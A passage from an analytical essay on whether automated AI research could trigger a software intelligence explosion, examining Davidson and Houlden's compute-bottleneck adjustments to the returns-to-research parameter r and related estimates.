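AI research takes experiments as well as ideas, and experiments take computation. In Davidson and Houlden's model, research output is labour^α × computation^(1−α), with α at about 0.5, so doubling labour alone raises output by only 41%. If computation and the number of researchers had grown equally fast in the past, holding computation fixed would halve r. Davidson and Houlden reduce it by only a quarter, from 4 to 3, because they argue that the most important experiments are about as large as the leading models, and that the number of those a laboratory can run hasn't grown. Halving r instead, while keeping their other adjustments, gives a final figure of about 0.8, which is below the dividing line.

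Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the shortage of computing power. More efficient software reduces the computation each experiment needs, so the same machines could run more experiments over time. Many AI researchers working together could find mistakes before a run starts and stop it once the result is clear. They could also focus on methods that need little computation, such as better prompting. And they could use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI did when it forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models that had used less than a thousandth of its computation.

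The last of these is the hardest to reconcile with Gundlach and colleagues' results. Predicting how a known design will perform at larger scale is easier than recognizing which new design will improve fastest with scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was modest in their smallest tests, and a design that scales even better might start out behind. Solvers provide little evidence on this because the estimates of r for SAT and LP count only authors. The Stockfish estimate, which takes computation into account, was 0.83.

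Fixed computation would also remove a source of progress that has little to do with research. If most past gains came from using a few methods at ever larger scales, estimates of r overstate the contribution of research. Davidson and Houlden's reduction from 3 to 1.7 partly corrects for this. It replaces Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time for image recognition with OpenAI's 16 months, which comes from a fixed standard of performance. According to the Epoch AI newsletter, a higher rate of progress would raise estimates of r. Replacing 3 times a year with 10 roughly doubles r if effort stays the same, because a factor of 10 is 3.3 doublings and a factor of 3 is only 1.6.

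Its author concludes that an explosion is less likely than he had thought, though he still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain in one year at about 15%. He doubts the bottleneck mainly because better training data may have caused much of the recent progress. If it did, and its benefits don't depend on scale, automated researchers could keep improving the data on the machines they already had.
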